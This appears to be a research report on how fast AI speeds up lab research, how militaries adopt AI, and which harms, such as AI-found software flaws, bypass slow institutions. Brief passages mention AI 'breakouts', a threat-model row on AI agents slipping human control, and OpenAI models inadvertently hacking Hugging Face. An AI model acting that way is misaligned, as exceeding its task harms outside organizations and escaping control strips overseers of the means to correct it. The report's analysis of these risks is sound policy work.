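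Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. A large training run can last three months or more, no matter how many researchers are waiting for the result. Labs can partly avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this helps.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes the most on this question. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it said that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), citing the company's filing for a stock market listing, reported that the figure was over 90 percent by September.

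Code per engineer has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026). That is more than a fivefold rise between the two quarters, and no estimate shows Anthropic's research speeding up by a similar amount, so code output is not a measure of research speed. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

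Anthropic's broader measure is the share of its research and development that Claude leads, which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Claude "leads" when it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise (Huamani 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). About 90 percent of the work involves at least "collaboration," in which Claude does large pieces under close direction.

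OpenAI instead compares how long agents and people work. By mid-August 2026, its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less total time than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028. Google has said only that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

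These figures measure how much AI the labs use. They do not show how much faster the labs are moving.

### The bottleneck formula

The work that AI has not taken over limits how much faster the whole can go. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here *s* is the share of the work that AI takes over, and *k* is how many times faster AI does it. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 26 days' worth of it ten times as fast. That part now takes 2.6 days, the other 74 days are unchanged, and the project takes 76.6 days, a speed-up of 1.31. If the AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.35.

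| Share automated (*s*) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

People often use the wrong number for *s*, which must be a share of the time the work took before AI. Anthropic's 90 percent is a share of code. If writing code took half of a researcher's time, automating 90 percent of it gives an *s* of 45 percent and a ceiling of 1.8. The 26 percent has a similar weakness because it is a share of current work, and Anthropic says Claude now does some jobs that nobody would have done otherwise.

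AI-led work is not fully automated, so *k* has a limit too. If a person spends an hour directing and checking every ten hours' worth of work, that work cannot run more than ten times as fast. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic has found that code review has become a bottleneck now that writing code is quick.

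The formula assumes that research needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. If a lab can make up for scarce judgment by trying many more things, the gain could be larger. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that eight times the code could make a researcher 2.8 times as productive, if coding was half the job and the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had published a lower guess in October 2025. It expected engineers to become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90 percent of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code.

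### Asking people how much faster they are

Staff impressions are an unreliable measure of how much AI speeds up work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

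METR (2026) reported newer data in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks in about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no gain. METR thought the results probably understated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would have helped them most. Neither trial tested the agents of late 2026, so the slowdown found in the original trial doesn't show how AI affects developers now.

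The trials do cast doubt on surveys. In March 2026, 130 research staff at Anthropic estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, a Claude model, compared with working without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May 2026, had concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

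Even a real fourfold gain in people's output would speed up overall progress by much less, because progress also depends on chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labor would have to run five times as fast to double overall progress. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times as fast, and Anthropic's own estimate implies about forty. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of labor speed, a fourfold gain would make it 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess, 1.6 times on the AI Futures Project's model and 1.3 times on Anthropic's estimate.

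### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on overall speed comes from the eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it did so to keep information from other AI developers.

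METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

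Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then Anthropic would be running at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the pace has instead risen to 1.3 or 3 times its old level, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of about 1.2 or 2.1 times, respectively.

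Speeding up only the work that Claude leads could make research at most 1.35 times as fast, but an overall speed-up of 1.7 is still possible because Claude also helps with most of the rest. If the 26 percent that Claude leads ran five times as fast, the 64 percent done in closer collaboration would need to run only about 1.4 times as fast to produce 1.7 overall.

The estimate has two weak points besides the redactions. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The comparison period also includes months before Anthropic had a reasoning model. Since reasoning models improve faster than conventional ones, some of the apparent speed-up may come from the switch to reasoning models. In earlier data, Epoch AI found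 no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined.

### The skeptics' replies

Skeptics can accept METR's figure and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow. They expect that until AI matches top people at nearly everything, each automated task will shift the bottleneck to another. The *AI 2027* team agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on this in Asterisk, where both sides expected research to speed up during that period, "but not dramatically so." They gave no number, and a doubling could fit either side's view. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, placing the main obstacles outside the lab, where better technical design cannot remove them.

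Their strongest point concerns judgment. Anthropic asked its models what to do next at 129 points in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. High-level planning also remains a very small part of what OpenAI's agents do.

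Anthropic replies that most progress comes from trying something, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Suppose choosing a direction takes 5 percent of research time and AI does everything else. The formula would then allow a speedup of up to 20 times, even if AI never learned to choose directions. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap in 800 hours of combined work, while two people had closed 23 percent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The 20-times limit also assumes no shortage of chips.

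A skeptic can also point out that nearly all the data come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, one of which is about to sell shares. That is a good reason to discount the code figures, but it explains METR's result less well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

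Anthropic's public statements had also been on the low side. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic had a reason for caution, since a high figure would count as a warning sign under its own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low.

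### The measurement that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the time a lab takes to halve the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Chan and colleagues start from 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and their central estimates held, the next three halvings would take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. With people still doing part of the work, the times should shrink more slowly. If they stayed near 4.5 months through 2027 while AI came to lead more than half the work, the skeptics would be right that the bottleneck had moved.

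That figure could mislead if the lab was also buying many more chips for experiments. An outsider would need to know how the lab divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of this information by reporting how the company allocates its computing power.

To test whether chips limit research, a lab could give randomly chosen teams ten times the usual allowance of AI agents but no extra chips for experiments, then compare their results with those of other teams after three months. If the extra agents made little difference, computing power would be the limit. No team would have to work without AI, the requirement that spoiled METR's later trial. Anthropic could also repeat its test of research judgment on moments picked at random, instead of sorting them first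 by whether the researcher had chosen well.

A lab could publish the halving time without revealing the methods behind it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures, because much of the relevant data exists only inside the labs.

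## Estimating how fast militaries and governments adopt AI

Faster research gives laboratories better models sooner, but Horowitz and Kahn base much of their case against racing for AGI on the delay before anyone uses those models. Planners therefore need to know how long that delay lasts in institutions like the Pentagon and whether better AI will shorten it.

### Why invention and use come apart

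Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but battleship officers dominated its navy, and at first they used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleship guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in the battleship and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Horowitz generalized from cases like this in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of a military innovation depends mostly on its financial intensity, which is the money a state needs to buy or build it, and on the organizational capital it requires, which is the ability to change recruiting, training and operations to suit it.

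| | Little organizational change | Much organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Nuclear weapons | Carrier warfare |
| Cheap | Software that sorts drone video | Suicide bombing |

Rich states could add nuclear weapons without reorganizing their armies. Carrier warfare was much harder to adopt. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and most other naval states chose submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Suicide bombing cost little, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA would have had to reorganize around it and never did, while al-Qaeda adopted it. A new weapon can also favor a latecomer. When the dreadnought made earlier battleships obsolete, Germany had no large old fleet to replace and gained on Britain.

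Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applied the theory to AI. Training an advanced model takes a lot of hardware, but the finished model is cheap to run, easy to copy and often has commercial buyers. For many uses, the main obstacle is therefore organizational, and its size depends on the use. Software that sorts drone footage doesn't change any high-status military job. Replacing a few crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would change which officers rise to the top, so Horowitz expected resistance. His example was the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, but which the U.S. military never funded for production.

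In a related argument about whole economies, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that a general-purpose technology such as electricity shifts power toward the country that spreads it through many industries, which may not be the country that invented it. The spread depends on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers able to apply the technology. The introduction to ChinaTalk's interview with Ding, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, reports his finding that China is much weaker at spreading technology than most commentary assumes. He thinks the United States is better placed to build the skills needed for AI.

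People who accept the diffusion argument disagree about which country it favors. Horowitz and Kahn think Beijing has the better approach, and Jessica Brandt of CFR, writing in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, suggests that China's authoritarian system may help it adopt AI for national security. Ding and Brandt could both be right, because a government can order its officers to use a program more easily than it can supply a whole economy with engineers.

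### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven was an easy case for AI adoption by Horowitz's reasoning. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to have algorithms search drone video for objects of interest. Google worked on it but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later supplied the Maven Smart System, which combines drone and satellite images with troop records, supply data and intelligence reports.

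Seven years after Project Maven began, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year deal to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with an established place in the regular budget, by the end of the fiscal year.

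The number of users then doubled. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes the Pentagon official James Mazol as saying that about 50,000 people used Maven in January and over 100,000 by late September. Mazol linked the increase to Operation Epic Fury, the war with Iran. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on October 1 the Marine Corps began offering accounts to all authorized personnel in a long list of commands. The instructions require each command to name someone to lead the rollout and to find that person's counterparts above and below, so even a software license takes a lot of organization.

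Maven has also taken on more functions. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among its other uses.

Stanley, who runs the office responsible for military AI, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That number does not show how many targets they would have hit without the software or how many were the right ones. At the same conference, he said the department is "really good" at tactical uses but acknowledged that it is not good at connecting its data all the way back to procurement, which a war of 90 or 180 days would require.

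Both camps can cite this history. Even an easy case took seven years to reach a contract for thousands of users, and after nine years its users are still only about 3 percent of a department of roughly three million people. But the number of users doubled in about eight months once a war created demand.

### Access, testing and a new command

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Opening an account changes little about how a unit works. Early in 2026 Horowitz wrote, in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, that the department was mostly still in "experimentation mode," even with proven kinds of AI, and needed to spend more on AI close to the battlefield. Brandt noted that the department had moved its chief AI office out of the top tier of leadership in 2025, and asked whether that would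 speed adoption or add hurdles. Both wrote before the Iran war. Maven's growth since then is evidence against Horowitz's description of targeting and command, but much weaker evidence against it for the rest of the department.

Testing remains a bottleneck for adoption. Software needs security approval before it can run on a military network, and an AI system also needs evidence that it does its job reliably. Respondents to the IST survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues broadly agreed that the government cannot benchmark or verify AI systems on its own. Without that ability, officials must either delay a system or field it based on the vendor's claims. In the survey's foreword, Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its first years, and Reiner write that the algorithms failed where data was dirtiest, testing fell short and stakes were highest.

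Secure computing is also scarce. Mazol told the conference that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. The department has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal," a program for government-owned, contractor-operated centers. In the terms of adoption-capacity theory, commercial demand has made the technology cheap, and secrecy makes it expensive again.

The largest organizational change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*) and is supposed to advance autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service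 secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army is also creating a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command under an October 1 memo (Scanlon 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set deadlines for work on the command. The command is meant to begin operating by October 1, 2027, a year and a day after it was announced.

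Creating a combatant command is close to the kind of change that Horowitz expected militaries to resist. His 2018 article cites research by Stephen Rosen showing that armed forces adopt an innovation when they promote officers who specialize in it, and a combatant command creates senior posts for such officers. The command could open on time and still achieve little if the services keep filling their top ranks from the older specialties. It will take years to see whether they do.

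### What China's military is known to use

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants to move from an "informationized" force, organized around networks, to an "intelligentized" one that uses AI to speed up communication and decisions. Adam Segal, in the collection by McGuire and colleagues, reports some evidence that private firms are supplying more of the PLA's technology, though the older defense companies remain the largest suppliers. He also warns that diffusion in China is harder to measure than innovation.

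Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of PLA procurement documents that found sustained interest in detecting American ships and space systems. They also cite a July 2026 press investigation into a proposal to trade Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian drone now in use has already benefited.

Procurement documents show what the PLA wants, which may differ from what its units have. The best-documented Chinese use of advanced AI is in hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an attack by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A hacking team can adopt such a tool without reorganizing an army, so the case is weak evidence of how fast the PLA's ships and brigades are adopting AI.

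China has not fought a large war since 1979, so the PLA has had no equivalent of the Iran campaign to push its officers to use new software or to show which tools fail.

### What practitioners and businesses report

The IST survey asked practitioners, in open questions, what would help or hinder the military's use of AI. They mentioned people most often, especially the shortage of staff who understand what AI can and cannot do. Many called data the main technical constraint, because military records are split between systems that cannot exchange them and are further divided by classification rules. About a quarter of the answers on constraints named slow procurement. A large group blamed a culture "that confuses caution with control" and has almost no tolerance for a failed program. One respondent thought the military that learns fastest would beat rivals that had slightly better AI.

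These answers support Horowitz's view that organization is a harder problem than money, since few respondents thought money was the main obstacle. They don't show how much each obstacle matters, because the survey team sorted free-text answers into themes with help from a language model. One respondent ranked data above computing power, while Mazol put computing among the department's biggest challenges. Mazol was seeking money for data centers, but the constraint he described on classified data is real.

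Private firms face fewer rules, yet they too have adopted AI gradually. About a quarter of U.S. businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16 percent use it daily. Early in 2026, Vinh Nguyen of CFR wrote that more than 80 percent of American workers use AI systems their employers have not approved. If Gallup is right, that cannot be true of the whole workforce, so his figure probably comes from a narrower group.

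AI use has not yet brought widespread profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey, even though the best models' time horizon in METR's tests rose about eightfold over roughly the past year. The survey could miss larger gains at the companies already reporting an effect, and profits may come later.

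In 2025, Horowitz and Kahn cited industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, often because firms could not integrate the tool or had chosen the wrong problem for it. Those pilots predate the agents of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what agents will do.

### If research speeds up, does adoption follow?

Analysts concerned about AGI can use adoption-capacity theory to argue that adoption will be fast. Electricity and early computers required organizations to rearrange their work, but an agent that does a job much as a person would requires less reorganization. Aschenbrenner called such a system a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay. He expected companies to find it easier to use than a chatbot, so its economic value could jump before they had finished integrating earlier models.

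If he is right, better AI lowers the organizational demands of using it, and the skeptics' theory would predict fast adoption. Agents can also write the code that links incompatible databases, and many IST respondents called that incompatibility the binding constraint. McGuire predicted early in 2026 that AI would handle week-long projects within the year, and that military and intelligence agencies would use it to find vulnerabilities and plan operations. The first part came true in November for METR's software tasks, at a 50 percent success rate.

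War can also force militaries to adopt technology faster. Maven's users doubled in a year that included a major campaign, and Ukraine went from improvising drones to producing millions a year while fighting for its survival. Planners who expect a crisis should not assume that adoption will stay at its peacetime rate.

Skeptics answer that no ready-made AI worker exists for many military jobs. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a podcast interview, Horowitz says that a model trained on the internet will not detect a Russian missile launch any sooner. Earlier detection requires specialized data, and staff need new training and procedures to work with the result. He thinks AI could be in every military system within a decade, so his doubts are about the timetable and particular uses.

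Cutting the training short can lead to automation bias, which means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. An example is treating an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time as if it were right 95 percent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. A military that gives everyone an account and a one-hour course could leave most of its staff knowing only a little, which is the most dangerous level.

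According to Nguyen, adoption also slows because organizations hesitate to give an agent sensitive data or authority when they cannot see what it is doing or confirm whose it is. The AI breakouts of summer 2026 gave organizations more reason to hesitate.

Lindsay argues that automating prediction makes armies depend even more on people, because he holds that judgment must stay human. If he is right, a headquarters that adds AI may need more experienced officers, at least for a time. His argument applies best to command decisions and is weaker for spare-parts forecasts or software patches, where people can set the goal once and check the result.

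Some of the delay is deliberate. In the IST survey, 56 percent of respondents wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorization, and 62 percent ranked decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three military worries. People with those views would not want adoption to keep pace with research in every field.

So far, the business figures support the skeptics. Maven's wartime growth only partly supports the concerned camp, because the doubling followed demand for an existing system rather than a large improvement in models. Adoption will probably speed up first in desk work, such as coding, analysis and logistics, where agents can take over tasks within existing jobs. It should be slower where a military has to change its weapons, legal authorities or chain of command.

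### A worked example: ten generations late

Suppose a military takes five years to field a system and never changes the AI model it chose on the first day. If developers release a new generation every six months, the model is 10 generations behind when the first unit receives it. If the system then serves for five years before it is replaced, the model ends up 20 generations behind. If fielding and service each take one year instead, the model is two generations behind at delivery and four at replacement.

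| Fielding cycle | Age on arrival / when replaced, new generation every six months | Age on arrival / when replaced, new generation every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 10 / 20 | 20 / 40 |
| One year | 2 / 4 | 4 / 8 |
| Three months | 0.5 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

The last column shows the effect of faster research. If laboratories double their pace and the military's cycle stays the same, the gap in generations doubles. The military would have to halve its cycle to keep the gap from growing.

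A military can avoid much of the problem by building the data links, screens and permissions once, separately from the model, then replacing the model as better ones appear. The three-month row would then apply to the model even if the rest took five years to build, as long as testers can approve each replacement in three months. Some jobs also don't need the newest model. A model that reliably sorts drone video may be useful for years, but one that defends a network may not be if the attackers have newer models.

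How much AI could shorten the cycle depends on which steps take up the time. The figures below are invented, except for the budget wait, which is based on the Pentagon's usual two years. In this example, AI makes building and paperwork ten times faster and cuts testing time by a third.

| Step | Months now | Months with AI | What AI cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget request and approval | 24 | 24 | Congress's calendar |
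| Building and connecting the system | 15 | 1.5 | Construction of secure data centers |
| Security and classification paperwork | 6 | 0.6 | An official's decision to accept the risk |
| Testing | 9 | 6 | Live trials |
| Training and doctrine | 6 | 6 | Practice with the system |
| Total | 60 | 38.1 | |

The model would now arrive about six generations old instead of ten. Even if the agents needed no training or doctrine, as the most optimistic version of the drop-in worker implies, the total would still be 32 months. But if officials could pay from an existing program and skip the budget wait, they would save 24 months without any help from AI. Together with the AI savings in the table, this would shorten the cycle to about 14 months, or a little over two generations. Maven's recent growth had the advantage of existing money, because the Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling the year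 before.

The Pentagon is already trying to shorten some of the paperwork. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an experiment in using AI for classification, after a memo attributed "dysfunction" to outdated procedures. AI can also run thousands of simulated tests, draft a legal review of a weapon and check records for a security clearance. But an authorized person still has to approve the weapon or grant the clearance, and exercises at sea still take as long as the ships need to carry them out.

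Testing can also take longer than necessary if officials demand perfection. Horowitz suggests comparing a system's performance with that of whatever did the job before. A warning system that errs one time in fifty might seem unacceptable on its own but still perform better than the tired watch officer it assists.

A criminal group that downloads a model can skip almost all of these steps, because it does not have to wait for an appropriation, get the model accredited or write doctrine.

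## Finding the effects that do not wait for institutions

Criminals who can use a new model the day they get it are an exception to the slow adoption that Horowitz and Kahn's argument relies on. Analysts therefore need to assess the speed of adoption separately for each effect they fear, rather than for AI as a whole.

### Who has to adopt what

1. Describe the effect as an event. "AI transforms cyber conflict" is too vague to trace, but "criminals shut down a hospital chain's computers" is not.
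2. List everyone who would have to start using something new before the event could happen, and what each would have to change, such as a tool, a skill, an organization or a law.
3. Estimate how long the slowest of those changes would take. That is the delay between the capability and the effect.
4. Do the same for the people who would have to prevent the event.

If a harm can occur only after slow institutions adopt the technology, the diffusion argument holds and governments will have time to react. But when a few people can cause the harm and thousands of organizations must change to prevent it, slow adoption leaves the defenders exposed for longer. An analyst who accepts the skeptics' claim that bureaucracies adapt slowly should therefore worry more about effects of this kind.

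The test splits Mitre's five problems.

| Problem | Who has to adopt what before it happens | Does it wait for institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | For a disabling cyber strike, a state's hacking unit and the commanders who would rely on it; for a new physical weapon, factories and troops as well | Partly |
| Systemic shifts in power | Whole militaries, which must reorganize around AI | Yes |
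| Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction | A small group with a model, materials, equipment and practical skill | No, but physical work slows it |
| Artificial entities with agency | Only the developer that builds and runs the system | No, unless control slips away gradually as people hand over decisions |
| Instability on the way | Nobody; leaders need only believe that a rival is close | No |

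Only the shift in power fits the diffusion argument completely. A cyber strike partly fits, because a general would have to trust an untried tool enough to risk retaliation by using it. The last column covers speed, not likelihood, so an event that needs no adoption may still never happen.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The strongest evidence comes from cybersecurity. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

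An attacker needs to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats the two skills separately. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because some early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos.

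The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much searching. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

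The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, though it finished one of them in only three of ten attempts. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Skeptics can therefore still question the threat to the most valuable targets, but this uncertainty offers little reassurance to less protected ones, such as small hospitals.

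Defenders had exclusive access to Mythos-class models only briefly. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

### More flaws than people can patch

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, report and fix flaws. The company's public dashboard tracks flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products.

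| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| The software's maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Some reports went straight to maintainers without outside review, so the rows are not strictly subsets of one another. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and Anthropic (2026) notes that a released fix may not be widely installed.

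The security company VulnCheck counted 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), using entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers only part of the findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sets of figures and judges some of VulnCheck's criticism sound and some of it a misreading. Neither count includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products.

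VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that a maintainer sees no reason to fix. Of 34 published reports on curl from a newer Anthropic scanning service, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, with nine still pending. A planner should not treat 37,966 as a count of exploitable flaws.

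The delay depends mostly on who fixes the flaws. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks.

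AI can leave users worse off even though it helps both attackers and maintainers. Suppose both groups learn of a flaw on the same day. In the table, the two weeks for writing a fix is Anthropic's average, and the other figures are invented.

| | No AI | Attackers use AI | Both sides use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until attackers have a working exploit | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Days until maintainers release a fix | 14 | 14 | 4 |
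| Further days until a user installs it | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Days the user is exposed | 0 | 55 | 45 |

Faster fixes recover only ten of the 55 days, because installation takes as long as before. If the user's device updated itself within a day of the fix, the exposure would disappear. The danger is greatest for organizations that cannot update automatically, often because they run old equipment or cannot risk an interruption. These are the same organizations that skeptics describe as slow adopters.

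### Effects that begin inside the laboratory

An AI model can have some effects even if no one outside the company that built it adopts it. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident is weak evidence that an AI would pursue power for itself, but it shows that a model can harm an outside organization before its developer has offered it to anyone.

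The discoveries in cryptography also began inside the labs. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the U.S. government before the announcement and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

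Officials had reacted three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other U.S. bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

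Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody has named the algorithms or disclosed whether the weaknesses break them or only erode the mathematical assumptions behind them. Without those details, readers cannot tell from the announcement how much damage an attacker could do.

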